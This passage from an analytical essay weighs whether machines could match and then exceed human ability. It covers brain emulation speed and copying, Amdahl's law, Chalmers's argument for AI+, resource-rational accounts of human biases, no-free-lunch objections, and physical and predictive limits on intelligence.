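Suppose engineers emulate the analyst's brain. The emulation vaguely remembers that margins fell a few years ago, has to look up when, and misjudges Linda just as the analyst does. While it runs at her speed, it is exactly human-level. Then the engineers move it to faster hardware, and it does a week's thinking in a day. They make fifty copies and give each one a company to follow. They could also use a method Sotala takes from Carl Shulman and save the emulation while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved version. The analyst could not keep up, even though each copy has her memory and biases.

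This example separates two arguments that people often confuse. The argument in five premises relies on human flaws that a machine would lack, while the argument from digital advantages relies on what a computer can do with any mind, however flawed. Speeding up the emulation removes one computational flaw, slow thought, but copying it removes none. Someone who believes that human biases are useful, or that every machine will inherit them, can therefore answer the argument from flaws but not the one from copying.

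The argument from copying is weaker when the copies are compared with a team instead of one person. Fifty copies easily outdo one analyst, but a bank can hire fifty analysts. Sotala concedes that organisations already get some of the benefit of parallel work by adding people, though not the benefit of faster thought. Fifty analysts would also make different mistakes and catch some of one another's, while the copies would start with the same blind spots. Against a team, the emulation's advantage would have to come mainly from speed, lower cost, or copies working together without rivalry. Sotala doubts that emulations would automatically co-operate any better than people.

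### How much speed is worth

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If a project takes six months of thought and six months of waiting, perhaps for a crop to grow or a trial to finish, a mind that thinks ten times faster cuts the thinking to 0.6 months and finishes in 6.6 months instead of 12. That is about 1.8 times as fast. A mind a million times faster than a person would still need six months and 16 seconds, so no amount of thinking speed can make the project more than twice as fast.

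If the work that took a fraction f of the original time is done n times faster, the whole project is done 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites for programs in which only part of the work can be divided among many processors. The project above has f = 0.5 and n = 10. If thinking took up nine-tenths of its original time, the same mind would finish it 5.3 times faster, and no increase in thinking speed could make it more than 10 times faster.

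The limit applies to a single project. If the waiting needs no attention, both the person and the machine can start other projects while they wait. The person then completes two projects a year, because each takes six months of thought. The machine completes twenty, though each still takes 6.6 months from start to finish. Sotala also notes that extra computing power can be used to solve a larger problem in more detail instead of solving the same problem sooner.

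Even a modest advantage is enough to support the weak claim. Sotala calculates that a mind 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month over a year. He thinks it would outcompete them if they had equal skills and resources.

### From AI to AI+

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets speed aside and does not count a faster mind as a more intelligent one. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. His argument for getting from one to the other has three steps:

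1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

Chalmers concludes that AI+ will follow soon after AI unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. A method is "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Given that definition, he says, the second and third steps follow immediately, so the argument depends on whether the method behind the first AI will be extendible.

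Chalmers thinks the method that produces human-level AI will probably be extendible, meaning that people could improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can improve almost any program, and if a learning algorithm produced the AI, they could improve the algorithm or train it for longer. He says biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be extendible either. Once an emulation behaves like the person it copies, making it more faithful won't make it more intelligent. Chalmers replies that emulation would still help people find an extendible method, for instance by letting them experiment on modified brains.

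The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that this step needs only a small, finite extension. That is a good answer if the machine is being compared with the average person and already matches that person on every task, because one improvement without a matching loss would make it weakly superhuman. But by Chalmers's definitions, the method may have to take a machine from the average person's level to beyond the most intelligent person's, and it could reach its limit somewhere in between. Recent systems offer some support for the step past the average person, since Gemini 3 Pro passed the human average on visual puzzles where its predecessor had fallen short.

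By "soon after" Chalmers means within decades, so his argument allows a machine to match people for years before exceeding them. It implies that equality would be temporary, not that the first human-level machine would be superhuman. He acknowledges that someone could deny even that equality would be temporary, by holding that human intelligence is near a limit or that we cannot build minds more intelligent than our own, though he finds neither idea very plausible.

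The argument also assumes that we can rank minds by intelligence, which Kevin Kelly would deny. Chalmers anticipates this objection and restates his reasoning about an intelligence explosion in terms of particular abilities, such as programming. The restated version works only if improving one ability also improves others, and he admits that this is far from certain for abilities such as wisdom.

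In his reply to critics, Chalmers argues that speed and numbers could make machines far more capable than people even if their methods of thinking were already nearly optimal. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and compares the gap between it and us to the gap between us and dogs. The example is more convincing for the project's calculations than for the bomb itself, because the project also had to build huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and fast thinking would not have built them in a second.

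### Holding a machine at the human level

If a machine would naturally exceed human ability, keeping it at human level would require deliberate limits. Programmers already impose such limits in video games, where computer-controlled characters could otherwise hit the player with every shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe how designers give these characters terrible aim and make them miss the first time.

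They recommend much more extensive limits for a general AI. It would have no more than 10 gigabytes of storage, a little less than the compressed text of English Wikipedia. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to stored items, and its decisions would take longer as the options became more complex. Developers would also have to stop it from rewriting its own code or buying computing power online. Limiting operations per second would not be enough, because the brain's methods may be inefficient and a better-designed machine could do more with fewer operations.

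Matching people exactly would be harder still. Designers would need to specify which questions people can answer in a given time and which answers they are likely to give. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that this is at least as hard as building a machine that passes the Turing test in general. They also admit that a machine so heavily restricted might not be generally intelligent. If so, the machine could match people overall only by exceeding them in some respects, which is what P3 requires.

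The argument fits abilities that come easily to computers, such as storage and arithmetic, better than it fits others. Nobody had to hold back GPT-5's long-term memory to keep it from exceeding a person's, for example. Where machines start out worse than people, developers have to work to bring them up to the human level. They could then stop, but they would have little commercial reason to.

### Machines that are slow or expensive

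The first machine to match people might think more slowly than a person or cost far more to run. Grace suggests that a machine that can do what people do, regardless of cost, could plausibly exist years before one that does it as cheaply as a person, though people often imagine both arriving together.

Suppose a machine writes the analyst's reports as well as she does and never misses a footnote, but takes a month to write each one. It is weakly superhuman at her job if there is no deadline, but useless if clients need the report by Friday. Price also matters if the comparison group has an equal budget. If the machine costs $10 million a report, the bank could instead spend that on a large team of analysts and someone to check the footnotes.

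How likely this is depends on how much computation a mind needs, and estimates vary enormously. Those that Sotala collected are in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). For a machine free to use any method that works, Bostrom suggested 10^14 in 1997 and Hans Moravec suggested 10^11 in 1998. For an emulation running at human speed, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that the most likely requirement was between 10^18 and 10^25, and they expected a million dollars to buy that much computing power between 2019 and 2044. An emulation that needed 10^25 FLOPS but had only 10^18 would run ten million times slower than a brain, taking almost four months to do one second of thinking. It would eventually reach human-level answers, but too slowly to be useful to an employer.

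AI Impacts raises a further difficulty about cost. No human brain can do every job, so the existence of brains does not prove that one machine could do every job for the price of one brain. A machine with the knowledge of every profession might have to store much more than a brain does. However, the human population as a whole has that knowledge, and each task costs only the labour of the person who does it. A machine could in principle match this by spreading the cost of its knowledge over many tasks.

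A high price would probably not last long either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a machine that costs a thousand times as much as a person would cost about the same as the person after five years. The prices companies charge for a given level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, fivefold to tenfold a year by one estimate and thirteenfold by another, partly because of competition. These trends may slow, and Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems might need much more computing power.

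Even the first human-level machine might not be slow. Language models already read far faster than people, although they don't yet match people on every task. If the first human-level machine is too expensive to compete with people, its developers will have several years to improve it while the price falls. By the time a machine costs no more to run than a person costs to employ, it will probably be better than the one that first matched people.

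## The case that human flaws are the price of human strengths

There is good reason to doubt P4, the claim that a machine could lose some human flaws without losing as much elsewhere. A courier with forty parcels who doesn't work out the shortest route isn't being stupid if working it out would take longer than driving the extra miles. If most human flaws are like this, a machine that got rid of one would lose something elsewhere, and might end up different from people without being better.

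### Good thinking on a budget

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this thought into a method for explaining how people think. In the classical theory of rational choice, people pick the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the calculation is free. Lieder and Griffiths charge for it. Among all the methods of thinking that a given brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of:

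*expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used*

A way of thinking has to be judged partly by what else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Resource rationality comes from AI research, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. A resource-rational mind can therefore make systematic errors, because avoiding them might take time and attention that would be more useful elsewhere. People don't calculate this trade-off in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly solved it already and left people with rules of thumb.

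One example is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on top of Everest might start from 100 degrees and adjust downwards. Each adjustment takes time, and later ones usually improve the estimate less. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects are what we would expect if people stopped adjusting once another step wasn't worth the time.

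They explain forgetting in a similar way. People most easily recall the things they are most likely to need again, based on how often and how recently those things came up, and they stop searching their memory when continuing is unlikely to be worth the effort. Our analyst's lost footnote fits this model, since she hadn't needed it for six years.

How close people come to the ideal varies. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, though their choices matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In some simple visual judgements, people gather more evidence than they need to maximize their earnings, although the usual complaint is that people think too little.

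### Deciding from one imagined case

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the bridge is faster on 70% of evenings like this one. If she could weigh all her experience at once, she would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. Instead she recalls one such evening and takes whichever route was faster then. She is right if the bridge was faster that evening and is faster tonight (0.7 × 0.7), or if the tunnel was faster that evening and is faster tonight (0.3 × 0.3), so she is right 58% of the time.

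*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the general formula. If the better option is right with probability p, and a majority of the imagined cases favours it with probability q, the person is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With one imagined case, q is 0.7 and the driver is right 58% of the time. With three, q rises to 0.784 and she is right 61% of the time. No number of cases gets her past 70%. The first case therefore gives her 8 of the 20 percentage points she could gain over a coin toss, and the next two add only about 3 more.

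Now suppose that each choice takes ten seconds to carry out, that imagining a case takes one second, and that a right choice earns a dollar while a wrong one costs nothing. In 1,100 seconds, the results are:

| Cases imagined per choice | Choices made | Share right | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 110 | 50% | $55 |
| One | 100 | 58% | $58 |
| Three | 85 | 61% | $52 |
| 101, at a thousandth of a second each | 109 | 70% | $76 |

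At human speed, imagining one case gains more over time than guessing or imagining three, even though it looks careless on any single occasion. Vul and colleagues average over all values of p and find that if a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, imagining one case is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining a case. If imagining took no time, the best policy would be to imagine infinitely many cases.

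There is some evidence that people think this way. When researchers asked for the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the best possible prediction. But individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only a cake or two. Lieder and Griffiths add that when people choose repeatedly between two options, they gradually switch to always choosing the likelier one as the money at stake grows, which is what they should do if extra thought takes effort.

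The same account can explain why people dwell on disasters. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* points out that extreme events affect decisions more than ordinary ones, such as another safe drive home, and suggests that this may be a sensible use of limited time. Someone who can consider only a few possible outcomes of a flight does well to include a crash, even though this makes flying seem more dangerous than it is.

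This explains human flaws fairly convincingly, but it gives little reason to think machines won't overtake people. The machine in the last row of the table imagines cases a thousand times faster than the driver. It doesn't make her mistake, and the only tradeoff is the electricity it uses. If people decide badly because thinking takes them time and effort, a machine that needs less of both should decide better, as P4 requires.

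More computation can't prevent every mistake, though. The machine is still wrong on 30% of evenings because the traffic is unpredictable. Some problems also grow too quickly for any hardware. Vul and colleagues note that there are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. For twenty objects, there are about 52 trillion. If one computer could just manage to check every grouping of ten objects, a computer a thousand times faster could manage thirteen. On problems like these, machines need shortcuts too, and their shortcuts will sometimes fail.

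### When ignoring information helps

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a stronger claim, that a simple rule which ignores most of the information can beat a complicated one even when thinking is free. The usual explanation relies on a standard result in statistics about the average squared error of a prediction:

*expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise*

"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in psychology. If a forecaster could learn the job many times, each time from a different sample of past cases, bias would be how far off the average of all those forecasts was. Variance would be how much the forecasts differed from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A complicated method can fit the past closely, which keeps its bias low, but it also fits the accidents of its particular sample, so its variance is high.

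Suppose our analyst forecasts growth with a model that uses thirty indicators and has a bias of 0 and a variance of 16. Her colleague uses only last year's growth, with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. If the noise is 4, the analyst's expected squared error is 0 + 16 + 4 = 20, and her colleague's is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The colleague's rule does better even though it is wrong in a consistent direction. With four times as much data, both variances would typically fall to a quarter. The analyst's error would then be 8 and her colleague's 13.25, so ignoring the other indicators would then be a mistake.

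In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with the rule of splitting the money equally among all the available assets. The models used past returns to estimate how the assets would perform, then calculated the best mix. Several were designed to limit the damage from estimation errors. None was consistently better than the equal split across seven data sets when the researchers tested them on later returns. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

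Simsek and Buckmann (*Learning From Small Samples*, 2015) studied simple rules more generally, such as deciding by a single piece of information or counting the points in favour of each option. They found, mathematically and on 63 data sets, that a learner using such rules makes substantial progress after only a few examples.

A faster processor would not produce another 240 years of share prices. With the same ten years of data as an investor, a machine might also do best to split its money equally, which would give it no advantage over an investor who already does so. This leaves less room for improvement, which is a problem for P5. It matters much less for P4, because the machine can use the simple rule as easily as a person can. It can also test both kinds of rule on old data and switch to the complicated one when it has enough data.

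### What a better memory or a wider channel might cost

Attempts to improve people challenge P4 more directly. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Hills and Hertwig (2011) argue that the mind balances competing demands, so increasing a useful trait does not always help. They describe two kinds of trade-off. Within a single task, performance often rises and then falls as the dose of a drug increases, so a stimulant can help people with poor attention and make others perform worse. Between tasks, improving one ability can weaken another.

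This is good evidence that simple changes to a human brain tend to have side effects. Evolution has already adjusted the brain's parts to one another, and a drug that reaches one part usually reaches many. The evidence is weaker for a machine with different parts. For instance, an archive of old footnotes need not affect the machine's attention, because the machine can ignore the archive until it needs to look something up, as an analyst can with notes in a filing cabinet.

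Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, sees a trade-off between fast communication and abstract thought that might apply to machines. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, his "embodiment factor" is the ratio of how much a mind can process internally to how much it can take in and send out, and it is high for people. An analyst with one page to explain a company to her client has to work out that the company relies on old contracts for its revenue, and she can then look for the same problem in other companies. A machine that can send the entire ledger to the client's machine does not have to identify the problem.

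Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether training on human data is enough to make up for this. It also matters whether the narrow channel is needed only while the ability develops. An accountant who learned to think in chunks because she can hold only about four things in mind doesn't forget the chunks when given a notepad. Developers might similarly train a machine with a narrow channel and widen it afterwards, though it is unclear whether the abstractions would keep improving.

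### Flaws as accidents

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks that many human flaws bring no compensating strength. In his book *Kluge* (2008), he argues that the mind is full of kluges, which are clumsy fixes that work well enough. Evolution modifies whatever already exists and can't go back to redesign it. The human eye is an example of the same process. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in them, which creates a blind spot. The octopus has a similar eye, but it has no blind spot because the fibres run behind the cells.

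In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Marcus apply this view to memory. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and pilots use checklists because memory is too unreliable when lives depend on it. People can recognise hundreds of faces from their school days but can't remember a ten-digit passport number or where they parked three hours ago. Tricks such as the method of loci, in which people imagine placing what they want to remember along a route, greatly extend ordinary memory. Davis and Marcus conclude that the usual limits of memory can't be inevitable limits of neurons.

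The last point is weaker than it looks, since the method of loci takes practice and effort, and Lieder and Griffiths already account for both. The contrast between faces and passport numbers is harder to explain by a shortage of resources alone, since a face surely contains more detail than ten digits. The obvious explanation is that our ancestors needed to recognize one another long before anyone needed to memorize numbers.

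Davis and Marcus also complain that an ingenious enough researcher can find a constraint that makes any behaviour look optimal. Some studies defend confirmation bias, for example, but define it narrowly as testing what one's theory predicts. The term usually also covers ignoring evidence against the theory, as people who believe the moon landings were faked do. Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this criticism. They say that a method counts as resource-rational only if it is the best one under the limits people actually have. They want researchers to measure those limits separately, which they admit is difficult. They also expect people to reason worse about matters that have little effect on their lives, such as astronomy. Davis and Marcus reply that people also reason badly when the stakes are high, since some drive drunk or die taking selfies.

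On this question, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lieder and Griffiths ask whether people use their brains well, and leave open whether evolution should have given them better brains. Even if people make perfect use of a memory that holds four chunks, a machine's memory need not be that small. Marcus doesn't think removing flaws is enough. In a later essay, he writes that machines could eventually have less trouble than people with shaky memory, weak self-control, confirmation bias and anchoring. But he adds that a machine can't reason reliably unless it can maintain a model of the world, however much memory or computing power it has, and he thought the machines of the time did this poorly.

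### Which flaws a machine could drop

Asking why evolution hasn't removed a flaw can help us decide whether a strength depends on it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) proposes testing a change to human beings by asking why, if it would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved that way. The paper accepts three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed, as when food that used to be scarce becomes plentiful. Evolution may have favoured something we don't value, since it selects for offspring and not for accuracy. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change, as with the wiring of the eye. If none of these fits, we should suspect that the change has a hidden drawback.

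Applied to machines, the test suggests three types of flaw. Some are accidents of human evolution, which a machine can avoid for nothing. Others come from a brain's limited energy, space and speed, and a machine can avoid them by paying in hardware and electricity. The rest come from the problem itself, and no mind can avoid them. The flaws from the first section fit these types roughly as follows:

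| Flaw | Most plausible type | What it implies for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Slow thought, one thing at a time | The brain's resources | Better hardware removes much of it |
| Working memory of about four chunks | The brain's resources | A larger one is possible, if Lawrence's worry is wrong or avoidable |
| Forgetting stored details | The brain's resources | Cheap storage can remove it |
| Failing to recall the right thing at the right moment | Partly an accident, partly the problem of searching any large store | Better search helps, but some misses remain |
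| Slips in arithmetic | An accident, since our ancestors had no long sums to do | A calculator removes them |
| The conjunction fallacy | Disputed: a useful shortcut, an accident, or a product of the question's wording | A machine can avoid it but won't automatically do so |
| Wrong conclusions from limited evidence | The problem itself | More evidence reduces them, but they never disappear |

Several flaws could reasonably go in a different row. Some apparent flaws are correct responses to the stakes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe how people tend to make the less harmful of two errors, even if they then make it more often. If eating a poisonous mushroom is 100 times as bad as throwing away a good one, a forager should throw away any mushroom with more than about a 1% chance of being poisonous, even though most of those she discards may be good. A machine picking mushrooms for her should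 do the same, but it could keep an accurate estimate of the risk, while she may come to overestimate it.

None of the three types is a serious threat to P4. A machine can avoid accidental flaws without giving anything up, and it can avoid resource limits by using more money and electricity. Limits set by the problem apply to people and machines alike. P4 fails only if a machine has to give up one ability to gain another.

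### No free lunch

Kelly, who denies that intelligence has a single scale, also argues that minds face this kind of trade-off. He compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things adequately but none very well. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, but its other mental abilities are weaker than ours. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and Kelly expects the same of artificial minds.

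The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the objection on his blog. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply by the blogger Kaura, summarizes his main points. Hoel compares mental abilities to sliders connected so that raising one usually lowers others. He cites savants, who excel at one thing and struggle with much else, and argues that specialists would outcompete any broad intelligence. He also appeals to a principle of "no free lunch", named after a mathematical theorem.

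Under the theorem Chollet cited, any two methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready proved it for search in 1997. Their proof assumes a finite set of options, methods that never try the same option twice, and equal weight for every possible way of scoring the options.

For example, suppose each of three boxes in a row either holds a coin or is empty, and a searcher can open two of them. Anna opens the left box and then, if it is empty, the right one. Ben opens the left box and then the middle one. Each finds a coin in six of the eight possible arrangements, as would anyone who opened a different pair. Only Anna succeeds if the sole coin is on the right, and only Ben succeeds if it is in the middle.

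Now suppose that coins come in runs, so that the row changes between full and empty at most once. This rules out a single coin in the middle, and coins at both ends with nothing between them. In the six arrangements that remain, Anna finds a coin in five and Ben in four. Anna is never worse than Ben and sometimes better, which is what we have been calling weakly superhuman. She still does worse than Ben in one arrangement, as the theorem requires, but that arrangement never occurs.

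The theorem therefore doesn't show that memory trades off against attention, or that a machine better than people at some human tasks would have to be worse at others. The machine could do worse only on problems that nobody has.

Kelly's engineering argument doesn't depend on the theorem, but it compares general machines with specialists when it should compare them with people. A specialist may well beat a general machine at its speciality. But to be weakly superhuman, the machine has to beat people, who are generalists too, and some generalists are better than others, as with Swiss Army knives. The machine can also use specialist tools, just as the analyst uses a spreadsheet.

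Kaura accepts that machines will face trade-offs eventually, but argues that most of the ones we know about apply only to living things. A bigger brain needs more energy, gives off more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances between them, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Human brains also spend much of their capacity on getting along with other people and on reproducing. A machine that doesn't need some of those skills could trade them for others. That trade works only if the tasks on the list don't require those skills, and many human jobs, including the analyst's, require getting along with people.

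Kaura also points out that among people, different mental abilities tend to go together, which is the opposite of what Hoel's sliders suggest. But this could be true even if every brain faces a trade-off. Some people may simply have healthier brains, and so more of every ability, just as people with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, although every household has to choose how to divide its money. Kaura's more useful suggestion is that a machine could turn its abilities on and off, or adjust how they interact, to suit the task. If a good memory interferes with creative thinking, people are mostly stuck with the balance they have, but a machine could use its memory when doing accounts and ignore it when looking for new ideas.

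At least one trade-off may not depend on biology. Most people find it hard to remember a three-digit number while doing mental arithmetic. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this happens because different tasks use the same internal representations and so interfere with each other. Sharing representations also helps a mind learn faster, because what it learns from one task carries over to others. An artificial network that shares its representations could have the same trade-off between learning quickly and doing two things at once. Its owners could keep the faster learning by running two copies, one to do the sum and one to remember the number, but they would need a second set of hardware. Running two copies would help less with a task such as judging whether a chief executive's evasive answer fits the figures, because one mind has to consider both together.

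## The case that the limit of intelligence lies near the human level

P5 is the claim that there is room above human performance on the tasks that matter. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, leave no such room. Researchers have also solved draughts, so a program can now play it without ever losing, and Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nothing could improve on a perfect solution.

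Intelligence could reach a limit for several reasons. Some problems may be impossible for any machine to compute, physics limits how much computing can be done, and the available information may not support a better answer than people already give. These limits are real, so P5 depends on how close people are to them.

### What any mind could compute

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no AI could be fundamentally more intelligent than people, meaning that people can already have every type of thought a machine could, including those involved in science, art and falling in love. He starts from Turing's discovery that one computing machine can do what any other can, given the right program and enough time and memory. He reasons that a brain is universal too, because it can follow any such program step by step. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in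 the interview *David Deutsch* that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity".

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas may be beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed to grasp an idea would be a computer, so people could build it and add it to their brains. He guesses that an ape could run a human mind if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron.

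Turing's result is a theorem about abstract machines. Applying it to everything in nature requires assuming that a physical system can compute a function only if a Turing machine can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls this the physical Church-Turing thesis. In its favour, quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If the thesis is true, an intelligent machine might solve problems in fewer steps than we do, but it could never solve a problem that no Turing machine can.

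*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the inference that human-level machines are possible because physics is computable. It argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that developers would have to model to build it. If so, machines would never reach the human level, and the question of exceeding it would not arise. But a machine doesn't always need a model of people to match their results; KataGo's developers, for example, did not have to model a Go player's brain.

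Universality doesn't account for how long a computation takes. Suppose a chess program takes a billion simple steps to choose a move, which a computer can do in about a second. Someone who knows no chess could carry out the same steps with pencil and paper, but at one step per second, the first move would take 32 years. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly argues that a truly universal machine has infinite memory, which people lack.

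Turing's theorem also doesn't address how much a mind learns from limited evidence, which is a large part of what we call intelligence. A universal machine can run a good chess program if it has one, but two universal machines could watch the same hundred games and only one might learn to play.

In a literacy survey, a fifth or more of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could learn to understand it if they acquired the right culture and knowledge, and compares them to relatives of his who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that people's brains differ as well as their culture and knowledge.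 The claim that a machine would be weakly superhuman doesn't depend on who is right, because it compares what people and machines actually do, not what they might do after a different upbringing.

Deutsch also allows that a computer could think faster than a brain, but he says people could then use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that it would be so easy. Even if it were, the machine would then be compared with people who had added hardware, and it would still think faster than everyone without it.

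### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. For one bit, the cost is:

*E = kT ln 2*

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the result is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

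Bremermann's limit on computing speed is about mc²/h bits per second for a computer of mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. The highest estimate mentioned earlier for emulating a brain was 10²⁵ operations per second, so a one-kilogram computer could in principle do about 10²⁵ times more. The limit is therefore far above the human level, though no one knows how to build a machine that comes close to it.

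Energy is a more serious constraint. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. In his view, Landauer's minimum is only enough energy for a bit that is wrong half the time, and a reliable bit takes up to fifty times more. He estimates that sending signals through the brain's wiring takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the small calculations at its synapses take about the same. He puts the brain's total at about 10 watts.

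*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that physics doesn't require any of this extra energy use. A computer could recover part of the energy it uses to make a bit reliable. Moving a bit need not use energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell estimates that one low-precision multiplication at a synapse takes about 6,000 electronvolts, because the brain uses noisy analogue signals. The theoretical minimum for doing it digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times lower.

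Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Computers that recover this energy may never be practical. The dispute is therefore much more about engineering than about the laws of physics, so an invention could change the answer.

Other estimates of the brain's efficiency differ enormously. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which processing one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly 17 million times Landauer's minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near that minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert also expects neurons to be far from the limit,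 because they use very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach the opposite conclusion. They calculate that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy for its computing and communication, an efficiency of 79%. But they infer how much computing the brain does from a model of groups of neurons, rather than measuring it. Their estimate is 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about as much as 78,000 modern graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). If the brain does a thousand times less computing than they estimate, its efficiency is below 0.1%.

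Even if Ma and Guo are right, efficiency is the amount of computing per joule, and a machine can use more joules. By Cannell's own estimate, an artificial brain would use about 10 watts at human speed and 10 kilowatts at a thousand times human speed. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the faster one would do a thousand hours of thinking for a dollar. At a million times human speed, it would need 10 megawatts. A brain-sized machine using that much power would be hotter than the surface of the sun, so its designers would have to spread it out, and signals would have to travel further.

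They could also keep the speed the same and run more copies. Cannell calculates that a single GPU from 2021 had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory it needed. Holding one network would take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run a thousand copies of it at once.

In the discussion of the reply, one commenter tells Cannell, "you just make more GPUs". Cannell responds that factories would take time to produce even ten times as many. He uses this limit on how quickly machines can improve to argue against an AI becoming vastly more capable overnight on the same hardware. He denies believing that people are near the upper limit of intelligence.

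### How far ahead anyone can see

A mind with unlimited computing power can still lack information. In essays from 2010 and 2016, Anderson and Neil Lawrence argued that the world's unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve. According to Sotala's summary in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), they argue that more intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because the number of possibilities to consider grows exponentially.

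Weather forecasts are a good example, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time. Suppose the error starts at e and doubles every d days. After t days it is e × 2^(t/d), so the forecast stays within an acceptable error L for:

*t = d × log₂(L/e)*

If errors double every d days, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by d × log₂(1,000) days, or about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days and forecasts are currently useful for ten days, a thousandfold improvement extends them to about thirty days. Another thousandfold improvement extends them to only about fifty, so a machine with measurements a million times better than ours could still not predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

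Sotala accepts that such limits exist but points out that their existence doesn't show that people are close to them. In this example, doubling the accuracy of the measurements would add two days of useful forecasts, and a machine that could forecast twelve days ahead would be better than people who can forecast ten. Sotala also lists two sources of error besides measurement, an imperfect model and too little time to compute, and a machine might do better on both with the same data.

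He also reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. The good performers include weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and the bad ones include clinical psychologists, parole officers and stock brokers. Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and soon find out whether they were right, while people in some other fields get too little feedback to learn from their mistakes.

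Poor human performance therefore has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for P5. If nobody can tell from a prisoner's file whether he will reoffend, a machine can't either. But if the file contains good clues and parole officers don't learn to use them because they rarely hear what happened next, a machine trained on a million cases with known outcomes could do better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect machines to do little better than trained people at persuasion or at forecasting events such as elections. Their claim is easier to judge by comparing how people and machines perform than by general arguments about chaos.

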